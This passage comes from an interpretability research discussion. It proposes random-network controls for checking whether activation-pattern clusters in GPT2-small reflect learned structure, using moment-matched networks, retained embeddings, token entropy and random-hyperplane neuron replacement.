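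The same choice of controls applies to activation patterns. We could cluster the patterns of a moment-matched GPT2-small and compare the clusters with those that Black and colleagues found. One of their clusters responds to decimal points in numbers, and a random network could easily produce it because the examples share a token. If we kept the trained embeddings, some clusters of synonyms might survive as well, since these embeddings often place related words close together. Clusters that depended on context and appeared only with the trained layers would be better evidence that those layers had learned something. Measuring each cluster's token entropy would help identify them.

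We could also adapt Korznikov and colleagues' approach of randomizing one component by keeping the trained activation vectors, replacing the neurons that produce the patterns with random hyperplanes, and clustering the new patterns. If the new clusters were as coherent as the original ones, training would have put the meaning into the positions of the activation vectors, and the learned boundaries would have added nothing.
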